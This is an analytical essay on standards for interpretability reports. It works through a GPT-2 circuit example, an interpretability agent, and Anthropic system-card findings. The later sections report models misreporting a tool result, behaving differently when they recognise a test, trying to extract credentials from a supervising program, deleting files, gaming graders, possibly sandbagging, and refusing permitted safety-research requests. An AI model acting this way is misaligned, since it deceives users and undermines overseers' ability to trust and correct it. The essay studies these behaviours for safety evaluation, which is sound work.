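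| Scope and expiry | The inputs covered, and the changes to the model that end the report's validity | Lan and colleagues on scope; Dhar and colleagues on updating test results; expiry for internal findings is an addition |
| Code and data | Everything someone else needs to recompute the results | Lan and colleagues |

The exact checkpoint matters because further training can change a mechanism without changing the model's name. Access determines which experiments were possible. Analysts who can read activations but not change them can train a probe but cannot do activation patching. If auditors had the weights for only two days, readers should know this before they are reassured by a search that found nothing.

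A report should define the behaviour and metric precisely, so that analysts can't look at the data and then choose the measure that gives the best result. It should include the prompts so that readers can check for confounds, such as a layout that gives away the label. It should also confirm that the analysts tested their explanation on prompts they had not used to develop it.

The report should give each claim its own row, with its type and evidence. Otherwise, strong evidence that an attention head matters can make a claim with much weaker support, such as one about the algorithm, seem more credible. The types can be the seven in the earlier table of claims, which range from "the information is readable from this layer" to "no sign of X was found".

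A report should describe its methods in enough detail to show whether a finding depends on one choice. Méloux and colleagues recommend varying the search settings and the strength of the corruption, and disclosing when a mechanism appears only under one setting. When they added noise to the word embeddings of GPT-2 small, the overlap between the resulting circuits varied most at a noise level of around 0.2, which testing a single level would not have revealed.

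Intervals and baselines can change what a result means. Suppose ablating a head lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7. The interval excludes zero, which suggests a real effect, but if ablating a random head in the same layer lowers accuracy by 3 points, there is little reason to single out this head.

A report should include failed searches and conflicting results, which authors have the most reason to leave out. If a probe suggests that a model has detected that it is being tested, but steering along the probe's direction changes nothing, the report should include both results even if nobody can explain the difference. A reader who sees only the probe result will assume that nothing contradicts it. For a failed search, the report should also give the share of known cases that the same search can find.

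A report should state how much its explanation leaves unexplained, so that readers don't mistake a partial explanation for a full one. The measure depends on the method. For a circuit, it might be the faithfulness gap and the worst completeness result, and for an attribution graph, the share of influence that comes from error nodes. These measures aren't comparable with one another, so the report has to say which it uses.

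Dhar and colleagues want developers to update a model's card with each major version and after significant further training. An interpretability report should also become invalid after either event until analysts rerun its main experiments on the new weights. If the effects fall within the original intervals, analysts can renew the report without repeating the whole study.

Code and data let other people find mistakes the authors missed. When a developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can't rerun the experiments, but they can still check the statistics if the developer releases the measured effect for every prompt.

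### An example: the indirect-object circuit

The example below condenses the study by Wang and colleagues into this format. They attributed most of GPT-2 small's success at naming the indirect object, such as "Mary" in "John gave a drink to Mary", to 26 attention heads.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and access | GPT-2 small, a public model with 12 layers of 12 heads; full access to weights and activations |
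| Behaviour and metric | Preferring the indirect object to the subject; logit difference, which averages 3.56 |
| Prompts | 15 templates with random names, places and objects; substitute activations from the same templates with three unrelated names |
| Main claim | Causal: on these prompts, 26 heads do most of the task while the MLPs run normally |
| Assumptions | The circuit includes every route; patching opens no other route; the logit difference captures the behaviour |
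| Failed search | No head had a significant direct effect on the queries of the S-inhibition heads |
| Unexplained | A faithfulness gap of 0.46 out of 3.56; the role of the MLPs; why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do |
| Conflict | The name movers have the largest positive direct effects, but removing all three barely matters |
| Scope | These templates; a second mention of the indirect object lowers the logit difference to 1.23 |
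| Code | Public |

The evidence follows, with one row for each kind:

| Evidence | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The name movers place an average weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. Over 500 sentences, their weight on a name correlates with how strongly they promote it (above 0.81) | These heads attend to the right name, and their output follows their attention |
| Ablation | Removing all three name movers lowers the logit difference by 5% | Other heads can replace them, so the model doesn't depend on these three alone |
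| Patching | Reversing the position information from the duplicate-token and induction heads causes at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the names causes less than 8% | The S-inhibition heads get the position of the first "John" from these earlier heads |
| Completeness | Gaps are small for ten random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but reach 3.09 for subsets found by a search | The circuit leaves out part of what the model uses |
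| Probe | None in the main paper | No claim |

A reader of the paper's abstract alone would learn that the three criteria support the explanation but also point to gaps. The table shows how large one of those gaps is. The conflict between patching and ablation also has its own line, which includes the researchers' proposed explanation, backup heads.

The form also shows what is missing. The main text gives no interval for the faithfulness gap and does not report how the circuit changes with resampled prompts. Miller and colleagues later found that the faithfulness score depends heavily on the ablation method, so an updated report would list several scores. Wang and colleagues had already named other gaps. For example, they did not have time to check whether the weights of the duplicate-token heads detect repeated words.

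An empty probe row keeps readers from assuming that a probe agreed with the other evidence or mistaking the missing result for a failed one. The study doesn't need a probe for its causal claim, so the empty row is not a fault.

The scope entry should also discourage people from applying the circuit to other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the output, but some of these heads did not attend to either name.

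### Are standards premature, restrictive or performative?

Lan and colleagues argue that interpretability should have standards now, although the field is young and researchers may abandon today's methods in a few years. They say general approaches such as patching and steering are likely to last, much as good programming habits have outlasted particular software tools, and that waiting would leave a larger and more disorganised literature to sort out later. Lin and Liu add that, under their rule, researchers need to state only the assumptions their experiments already require.

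These replies are stronger for some standards than for others. It would be premature to require mean ablation in every circuit paper, because the right ablation depends on the question. But requiring every paper to name its ablation would remain useful whichever method becomes standard. Most of the twelve items are reporting requirements like this one.

Others worry that standards restrict research or take time away from new work. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to cover only the minimum and to drop any requirement that nobody can justify. The amount of computation required is the more serious problem. Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 resamples to test a circuit's stability, and Lan and colleagues accept that exhaustive checks on the largest models may require too much computation. A workable standard would let analysts write "not tested" and leave readers to lower their confidence.

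Some researchers also regard interpretability as engineering and consider causal claims irrelevant to it. Lin and Liu answer that these researchers can describe their results without causal language, so the rule doesn't apply to them. That would not justify exempting a report that readers will use to decide whether to remove a component.

The hardest objection to answer is that authors will fill in the form without thinking. Dhar and colleagues describe "compliance washing", in which a developer satisfies a rule by disclosing something incomplete or selectively positive. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers learn to tell real assumptions from boilerplate, and they supply templates for each method. But templates also make boilerplate easier to produce, because an author can paste in "we assume that no dormant route exists" without having considered it.

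Measurements such as a detection rate, a baseline or a worst-case completeness score are harder to fake than written claims, because they require an experiment and an outsider with the data can recompute them. Authors could still choose easy test cases, so a report that includes every item should not count as proof of a good study.

### AI agents as authors and checkers

AI agents can already do some of this work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what each component of a known circuit does. The agent started from 20 prompts and a list of components. It proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments to test them, and repeated this until it settled on an explanation. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles.

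The researchers tested the agent on six published circuits and used GPT-5 to compare its explanations with the human experts'. The agent did fairly well but usually fell short of a perfect match. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one pass, did about equally well. By this measure, letting the agent design its own experiments brought no consistent benefit.

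A match with a published explanation is weak evidence that the agent analysed anything, because it may have recalled the explanation. When the researchers asked Claude directly about the indirect-object circuit, it recalled the heads and their roles, including all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. The researchers could easily have missed this problem, because Claude did not mention recognising the task during its analysis and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terms.

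To find out how much Claude relied on memory, researchers mixed the real experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance hardly changed until the shuffled share exceeded 70%, then dropped sharply. The drop means memory alone can't explain Claude's success. The steady performance before it is harder to interpret, because Claude may have relied on memory or recognised the real pattern through the noise.

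The published explanations are also an imperfect answer key. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in the small model Pythia-160M a previous-token head. On 150 ordinary texts, Haklay and colleagues found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the label would have lost marks, perhaps unfairly. (The label came from the indirect-object task, so the head may behave differently there.)

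The agent's attention tool leaves out the special token at the start of the input and rescales the remaining weights, which can make a nearly inactive head look active.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers exchange the QK matrices (where a head attends) and, separately, the OV matrices (what it moves). The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

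$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{QK}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much each exchange changes the probabilities of the next token. A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. For each head, it compares the average distance $a$ to its own group with the average distance $b$ to the nearest other group, as $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$.

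| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent (mean) | One-pass system (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit, but the experts clearly beat the systems on three of the five. Scores also varied a lot from run to run. On acronyms, the agent averaged −0.02 but reached 0.30 in its best run, well above the experts. A report that included only the best run would overstate the agent's performance.

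The swap test checks only how an agent groups heads, not whether it describes them correctly. The test may also place two heads close together because neither has much effect on the output. It agreed strongly with the experts' groups for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small (a rank correlation of 0.74) but hardly at all for the same task in Pythia-160M (0.03). Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

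There is even less evidence on how well AI models check reports. Lan and colleagues would like agents to run the code behind a paper and trace each claim to its sources, while people check the output for invented details. So far, they have demonstrated only a small checklist tool, on an explanation of the indirect-object circuit. This is a weak test because a language model that learned about the circuit in training could use that to fill gaps in the explanation. A better test would be to plant errors in reports on unpublished circuits and count how many the checker finds.

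An agent analyzing a new model has no published answer to remember, but it can still guess. Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one for entity tracking, in which a model tracks which object is in which box. Newer models may be better than Opus 4.1 at both analysis and guessing. A report written with an agent's help should state the agent's version, the number of runs and how the authors chose among them. It should also include the explanation the same agent produces from shuffled results. If that explanation is just as convincing, the experiments contributed little to the original one.

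## The interpretability findings developers publish about their models

The closest thing to a standard interpretability report is part of a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran before release. Anthropic's cards for its Claude models are detailed examples. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, is more than 200 pages long and consists mostly of behavioural tests. Analysts also examined the model's internals to explain odd behaviour found in those tests and to find out whether the model acts differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview has more experiments for both purposes.

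### Activation oracles

The analyses in both cards use sparse autoencoder features, steering and a newer tool called an activation oracle. This is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. Anthropic made the oracle for Opus 4.6 by fine-tuning an early snapshot of the same model. The analysts give it the residual stream at one token, and it writes 256 tokens about what the activation might contain, such as the language of the text, a word's grammatical role or a likely continuation. The Mythos Preview card describes a similar tool called an activation verbaliser.

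In one example, the analysts applied the oracle to the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the first line of a rhyming couplet. The oracle's text named a rabbit as the likely subject of the next line, which fits the "rabbit" features that Lindsey and colleagues found at the same point in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the text also described the couplet as casual internet writing, possibly from 2015 to 2020, and included an invented line from a blog about limericks. Readers therefore can't assume that the activation contains everything in an oracle's text.

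An oracle's output is associational evidence, like a probe's score. Unlike a probe, an oracle doesn't require analysts to decide in advance what to look for. But someone has to decide afterwards what counts as a mention of deception or testing, and Anthropic often uses another Claude model for this.

An oracle made from the model under study may also add things from its own memory. In December 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues published an experiment in which a fictional company, Jones Foods, wanted the model to play down concerns about animal welfare. An early snapshot of Opus 4.6 sometimes mentioned these instructions when a prompt only shared the experiment's format. The final version no longer did so on the prompt that Anthropic tested, but the oracle's descriptions of its activations still referred to Jones Foods and to December 2024. Anthropic concludes that the model still associates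 the prompt with the experiment. This may be right, but the oracle was also made from an early snapshot, so the activations might have carried only the unusual format and the oracle might have added the company's name.

Anthropic studied why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. At the word "next", before the user had mentioned vodka, the oracle already described the message as opening with Russian, and a feature for Russia became active. The analysts then searched the oracle's descriptions of five such conversations for names of languages and found that, long before the model replied, the language of its eventual reply came up more often than others. They could have strengthened the result by including conversations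 in which the model answered in English, to see how often the oracle mentions a foreign language when the model doesn't switch.

### A misreported tool result

Automated tests of Opus 4.6 showed that it sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned. In one test, the tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491.

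Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the analysts suspected that the model was deliberately misleading the user. They computed an attribution graph and found two competing routes to the answer. One started from an "ends in 92" feature at the tool's result. The other started from an "ends in 91" feature in the user's question, where the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The second route was stronger. Anthropic calls this a more benign explanation, in which the model attended to its earlier calculation and did not intend to deceive.

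The graph is good evidence of where the number came from, but weaker evidence of intention. A model deliberately hiding the tool's error would also need to get 491 from somewhere, most obviously its own earlier calculation. Anthropic does not describe an intervention on either route. An analyst could suppress the "ends in 91" feature and check whether the model then reports 492. The published diagram is also a schematic without a completeness score.

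After the model had written its answer, features for deception and false information became active. At the token after "491", the oracle's text described an assistant "attempting to provide a subtly wrong answer". The analysts also had the model write the user's next message, and the results included "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes that the model did not set out to deceive but afterwards recognised that its report was misleading.

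These three results agree, though each has another possible explanation. The oracle's description fits the situation loosely, because 491 is the right answer to the maths problem and wrong only as a report of the tool's output. The simulated user's doubt shows that the model can notice a mismatch between two numbers in the conversation, but does not show that it recognises its own report as deceptive. Running the same checks on conversations where the model reported the tool's result accurately would show how often these signs appear without misreporting.

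Anthropic says it has no evidence that this behaviour spreads to other forms of deception. Combining the methods was useful here even without an intervention, because the features alone had suggested a more alarming explanation than the graph did.

### Internal signs that the model recognises a test

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results will be too favourable. Anthropic distinguishes verbalised evaluation awareness, in which the model writes that it may be in a test, from latent awareness, in which only its internals suggest this.

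The analysts measured both verbalised and unverbalised awareness of being tested in automated audits of Mythos Preview, after removing scenarios that mention evaluation or monitoring. They applied the verbaliser at the start of each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming answer. A language model then judged whether the verbaliser's text mentioned a test. Of the turns, 83.0% showed no sign of awareness, 9.4% showed ambiguous signs, and 7.6% showed some kind of awareness, most of it unverbalised. Unverbalised awareness appeared in 28.7% of conversations.

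As a control, the analysts ran the same check on 465 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, a programming tool. Only 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed latent awareness. The rate in the audits was almost 30 times as high, so the verbaliser does not just produce talk of tests whatever the transcript.

But audits and programming sessions differ in more than whether they are tests. One audit featured a bank customer who seemed to be planning suicide, and another a buyer of enriched uranium. The verbaliser's output might mention safety tests whenever the subject is dramatic, just as the probe that Devbunova examined detected the layout of benchmark questions. Anthropic acknowledges that the false-alarm rate could be higher in real high-stakes conversations. For the suicide scenario, real conversations with people in distress would be a much better control than programming sessions.

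A second method, a difference-of-means probe, gave only limited support. The analysts built it from prompts that described a test and matched prompts that didn't. Its scores were noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbaliser-based judgements. The four conversations shown in the card are ones that both methods clearly flagged, so they provide little evidence of how often the methods agree.

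To test whether the awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic steered against it in both models. The analysts recorded activations on pairs of prompts, such as one in which the assistant is "undergoing testing" and one in which it is having a conversation. If $v_\ell$ is the difference between the two at layer $\ell$, they changed each activation $h_\ell$ to

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell - 0.1\,c\,v_\ell,$$

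where the constant $c$ is the same for every layer and makes $c\,v_\ell$ as long as an average activation at the middle layer. At that layer, the subtracted vector is therefore a tenth as long as a typical activation. This was roughly the strongest steering that did not start to produce degenerate text. For controls, the analysts made vectors from pairs that have nothing to do with safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

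| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness vectors tested | 4 | 3 |
| Vectors that moderately raised misaligned behaviour in audits | 1 | 3 |
| Level of misaligned behaviour after steering, compared with unsteered models | Above Opus 4.5, below Sonnet 4.5 | Below Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| Largest increases | Helping users with misuse; following harmful system prompts | Helping users with misuse |

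In Opus 4.6, the control vectors had substantially smaller effects than the one vector that worked. With four vectors and many kinds of behaviour to measure, one success could be partly luck, but different vectors had a similar effect in Mythos Preview, which makes this less likely. The cards show the sizes of these effects only in charts.

The account of the Mythos Preview experiment is also inconsistent. It says that all three vectors raised misaligned behaviour, and then that "the other evaluation awareness vectors" had modest or nonsignificant effects. The second statement is identical to a sentence in the Opus 4.6 card, where it makes sense because only one vector had worked, so it may be left over from that earlier text.

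Steering had little effect in other tests of Opus 4.6. In scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector. Steering also had no significant effect on the model's accuracy on two sets of biology questions, which Anthropic used to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

The blackmail result is less reassuring because steering did not remove the model's awareness that it was being tested. The analysts applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any token mentioned a test. By this measure, awareness was very common without steering and still fairly common with it, although the steered model almost never mentioned tests in writing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the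 model would act if it believed the scenario was real.

Counting a transcript as aware if even one token is flagged also inflates the rate, because false alarms accumulate over 50 tokens as they do over the turns of an agent's run. If the oracle and the judge together raised independent false alarms on 1% of tokens, they would wrongly count about 39% of transcripts as aware. Running the same procedure on 50 tokens from ordinary transcripts would measure the actual share wrongly counted.

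### Features that do not act as their labels suggest

A user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user insisted that it had done this before, the model searched for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a supervising program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during this attempt.

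Amplifying this feature unexpectedly made the model search less, because it more often called the task unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. In some other situations, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. An analyst who tried only one strength could have reported either effect as the feature's role.

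Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and its wrongness, so that a strong enough activation triggers refusal. In support, it notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to this feature were all negative, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". However, the similarity was weak, at 0.13 for the top three on a scale where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

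The analysts had clearer results on destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. They cut real transcripts off just before the action and let the model continue. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it reason less before acting and do more damage, while steering towards frustration, paranoia or caution had the opposite effect. Consistent with this, positive emotion vectors in unsteered transcripts were more active before destructive actions than before harmless continuations. Anthropic thinks the vectors work by changing how much the model deliberates. This fits the results, but steering changed both deliberation and damage, so it does not establish that one caused the other. The vectors also came from a large panel of candidates, and the card describes the groups that had reliable effects.

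During training, Anthropic also used features to find transcripts to review. Analysts chose features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged transcripts on which a feature's highest activation fell in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. In one, the model lacked a tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. This method can find cases to investigate even if a feature's label is slightly wrong. Anthropic never rewarded or penalised the model according to these features. Doing so could teach a model to misbehave without activating them.

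The analysts also looked for internal causes of the changes from post-training (the later stage, in which developers shape a model's behaviour). Cheating on tasks and overeager actions had become more common, but the analysts struggled to link these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect often changed during training. Simple text searches of the training data sometimes worked better.

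### The part these findings play in the overall judgement

Anthropic gives two interpretations of the steering results for Opus 4.6. The model may be more willing to help with misuse outside tests than its test scores suggest. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises any attempt at misuse, so the same suspicion would also protect against misuse outside tests. The experiment cannot show which interpretation is right, because every conversation in it was a test. Steering the model on requests from real users would help distinguish them.

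Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 discusses evaluation awareness under the claim that the model cannot undermine the alignment assessment. Evidence from the model's internals therefore helps determine how far to trust the behavioural tests, which supply much of the case for safety.

Anthropic's later assessments depended heavily on events outside its study of model internals. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic rated that model's alignment risk very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. With Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The rating was still "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus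 5.5, published on 22 September. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later card, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that "low" was still right.

### The cards and the twelve items of a standard report

The table compares the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview findings described above with the twelve items of a standard report.

| Item | What Anthropic gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | Whether a result comes from the final model or an earlier version | Identifiers for the earlier versions |
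| Access | Work by Anthropic's own staff, who could read and change activations | The time they spent |
| Behaviour and metric | Named kinds of misbehaviour, scored by AI judges | The values behind the charts of steering effects |
| Prompts | The wording of some contrasting pairs | The remaining pairs |
| Claims by type | Often a distinction between correlations and steering results | A type for every claim |
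| Methods and assumptions | The strength, scaling and layers of the steering | A list of assumptions |
| Results | Control vectors and 95% intervals | Stability under other contrasting pairs |
| Failed searches | No sandbagging found on biology questions; no clear internal cause for changes in training | Detection rates |
| Share unexplained | The share of ambiguous turns; awareness left after steering | A completeness score for the attribution graph |
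| Conflicts | The weak correlation between probe and verbaliser | Its size |
| Scope and expiry | Warnings that steered and ordinary tests differ slightly | A rule for when a finding lapses |
| Code and data | Excerpts from selected transcripts | Full transcripts, scores and code |

By this standard, the cards do well on controls and on reporting results that don't fit. The missing detection rates are the most serious gap for anyone relying on a finding of "no sandbagging". Anthropic calls its sandbagging investigation preliminary and notes that the biology questions are not the ones it uses to decide on safeguards. It could measure a detection rate by training a copy of the model to underperform whenever it recognises a test, then checking whether steering restores the copy's score. Marks and colleagues took a related approach in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), where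 auditors searched for an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. That paper is also the source of Anthropic's technique of having the model write the user's next message.

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists changes up to 6 March, including a drop from 83.97% to 83.73% on a web-browsing benchmark after a better check for cheating. None of the listed changes concerns the findings about the model's internals. This is only weak evidence that those findings are free of errors, because few people outside the company can check them.

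Someone with ordinary access to Opus 4.6 can give it a tool that returns a wrong answer and see what it reports. They can't check whether an "ends in 91" feature was active, what the activation oracle would write, or what steering does, because all of these require access to the model's activations. They could propose control vectors for Anthropic to run. Researchers can already test the methods on open models, for example by measuring how often an activation oracle invents details.

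Outside evaluations have not filled this gap. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, spent 10 business days testing its capabilities through an API, which let METR send prompts and receive answers. METR studied how far the model could speed up AI research and did not attempt to assess its alignment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

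Outsiders can still find behaviour for the developer to explain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused some requests to help with safety research. Anthropic reproduced the problem and reduced refusals on a set of such requests from around 60% to 14% in Opus 4.6. One of the remaining refusals looked suspicious because the model's objection made little sense. The user wanted to make tests more realistic, and the model said this would undermine safety testing.

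The analysts wondered whether the model's objection was a false excuse. They found features for harmful and deceptive requests active on the user's text, before the model had begun to answer, and no additional features for false excuses during the answer. They concluded that the model had mistaken the request for a harmful one. This interpretation is reasonable, but it assumes that a deception feature on the user's text reflects the model's view of the user, while the same feature on the model's own text may reflect its intentions. Suppressing the features on the user's text and checking whether the model then agrees to help would test the explanation directly.

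### A critique of the Opus 4.8 card

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May 2026, drew a detailed critique in June. The critic argues that some of the card's conclusions are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but praises its openness and doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. Three of the objections concern the alignment assessment.

Reading a model's written reasoning misses some of what matters. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about satisfying its grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. An activation verbaliser found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, and signs that the model was adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader in about 0.5%. The critic considers 0.5% the fairer figure to compare with 0.1%, but notes that Anthropic says it depends on the prompt and includes harmless cases.

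Either the written reasoning leaves out most of this behaviour, or the verbaliser is unreliable. The critic sees no easy way to tell which. The rates are so low that a false-alarm rate of only 0.4% would account for the whole difference between the two figures. But Anthropic sampled only some of the tokens in each episode, so the verbaliser may have missed cases. Planting grader-directed reasoning in some episodes and checking how many of them the verbaliser flags would address both possibilities.

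The second objection concerns evaluation awareness. When Anthropic steered Opus 4.8 to suppress it, the model became moderately more willing to help with misuse, and more prone to deceive and to leave out important information. But one of the meaningless control vectors reduced the model's written mentions of tests about as much as the real vectors did. The critic argues that the behavioural scores lose value whether or not the steering worked as intended. If it did, some of the model's honesty depends on its suspecting a test, and if it didn't, Anthropic's tool for checking this is unreliable.

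Of the two possibilities, the scores are less compromised if steering merely disturbs the model. The extra misbehaviour may then be a side effect, so the experiment fails as a check on the original scores but isn't evidence against them. To tell the possibilities apart, one would see whether the control vector that reduced mentions of tests also increased misbehaviour. If it did, the real vectors' effect on behaviour is little evidence about evaluation awareness.

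Results conflict even on the simplest measure of test awareness in Opus 4.8, which is how often the model mentions in writing that it is being tested. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic found more of these mentions than in other recent models, while Petri, an automated auditing tool, gave the opposite result.

The third objection is that the judges are too similar to the model they judge. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised its successor's training transcripts and scored some of its tests, and a version of it ran some of the audits. Anthropic had checked whether a Claude judge gives higher marks to work labelled as Claude's. The critic replies that this check detects favouritism but not shared mistakes, since two models with similar training may miss the same problem however the work is labelled. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a testing company, also evaluated the model, but on fewer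 scenarios.

This objection applies at least as strongly to the findings about the model's internals. For Opus 4.6, a fine-tuned copy of the model described the activations, and another Claude model decided whether the descriptions mentioned a test. Anthropic could check for mistakes the two models share by having people, or another developer's model, judge a random sample of the same descriptions.
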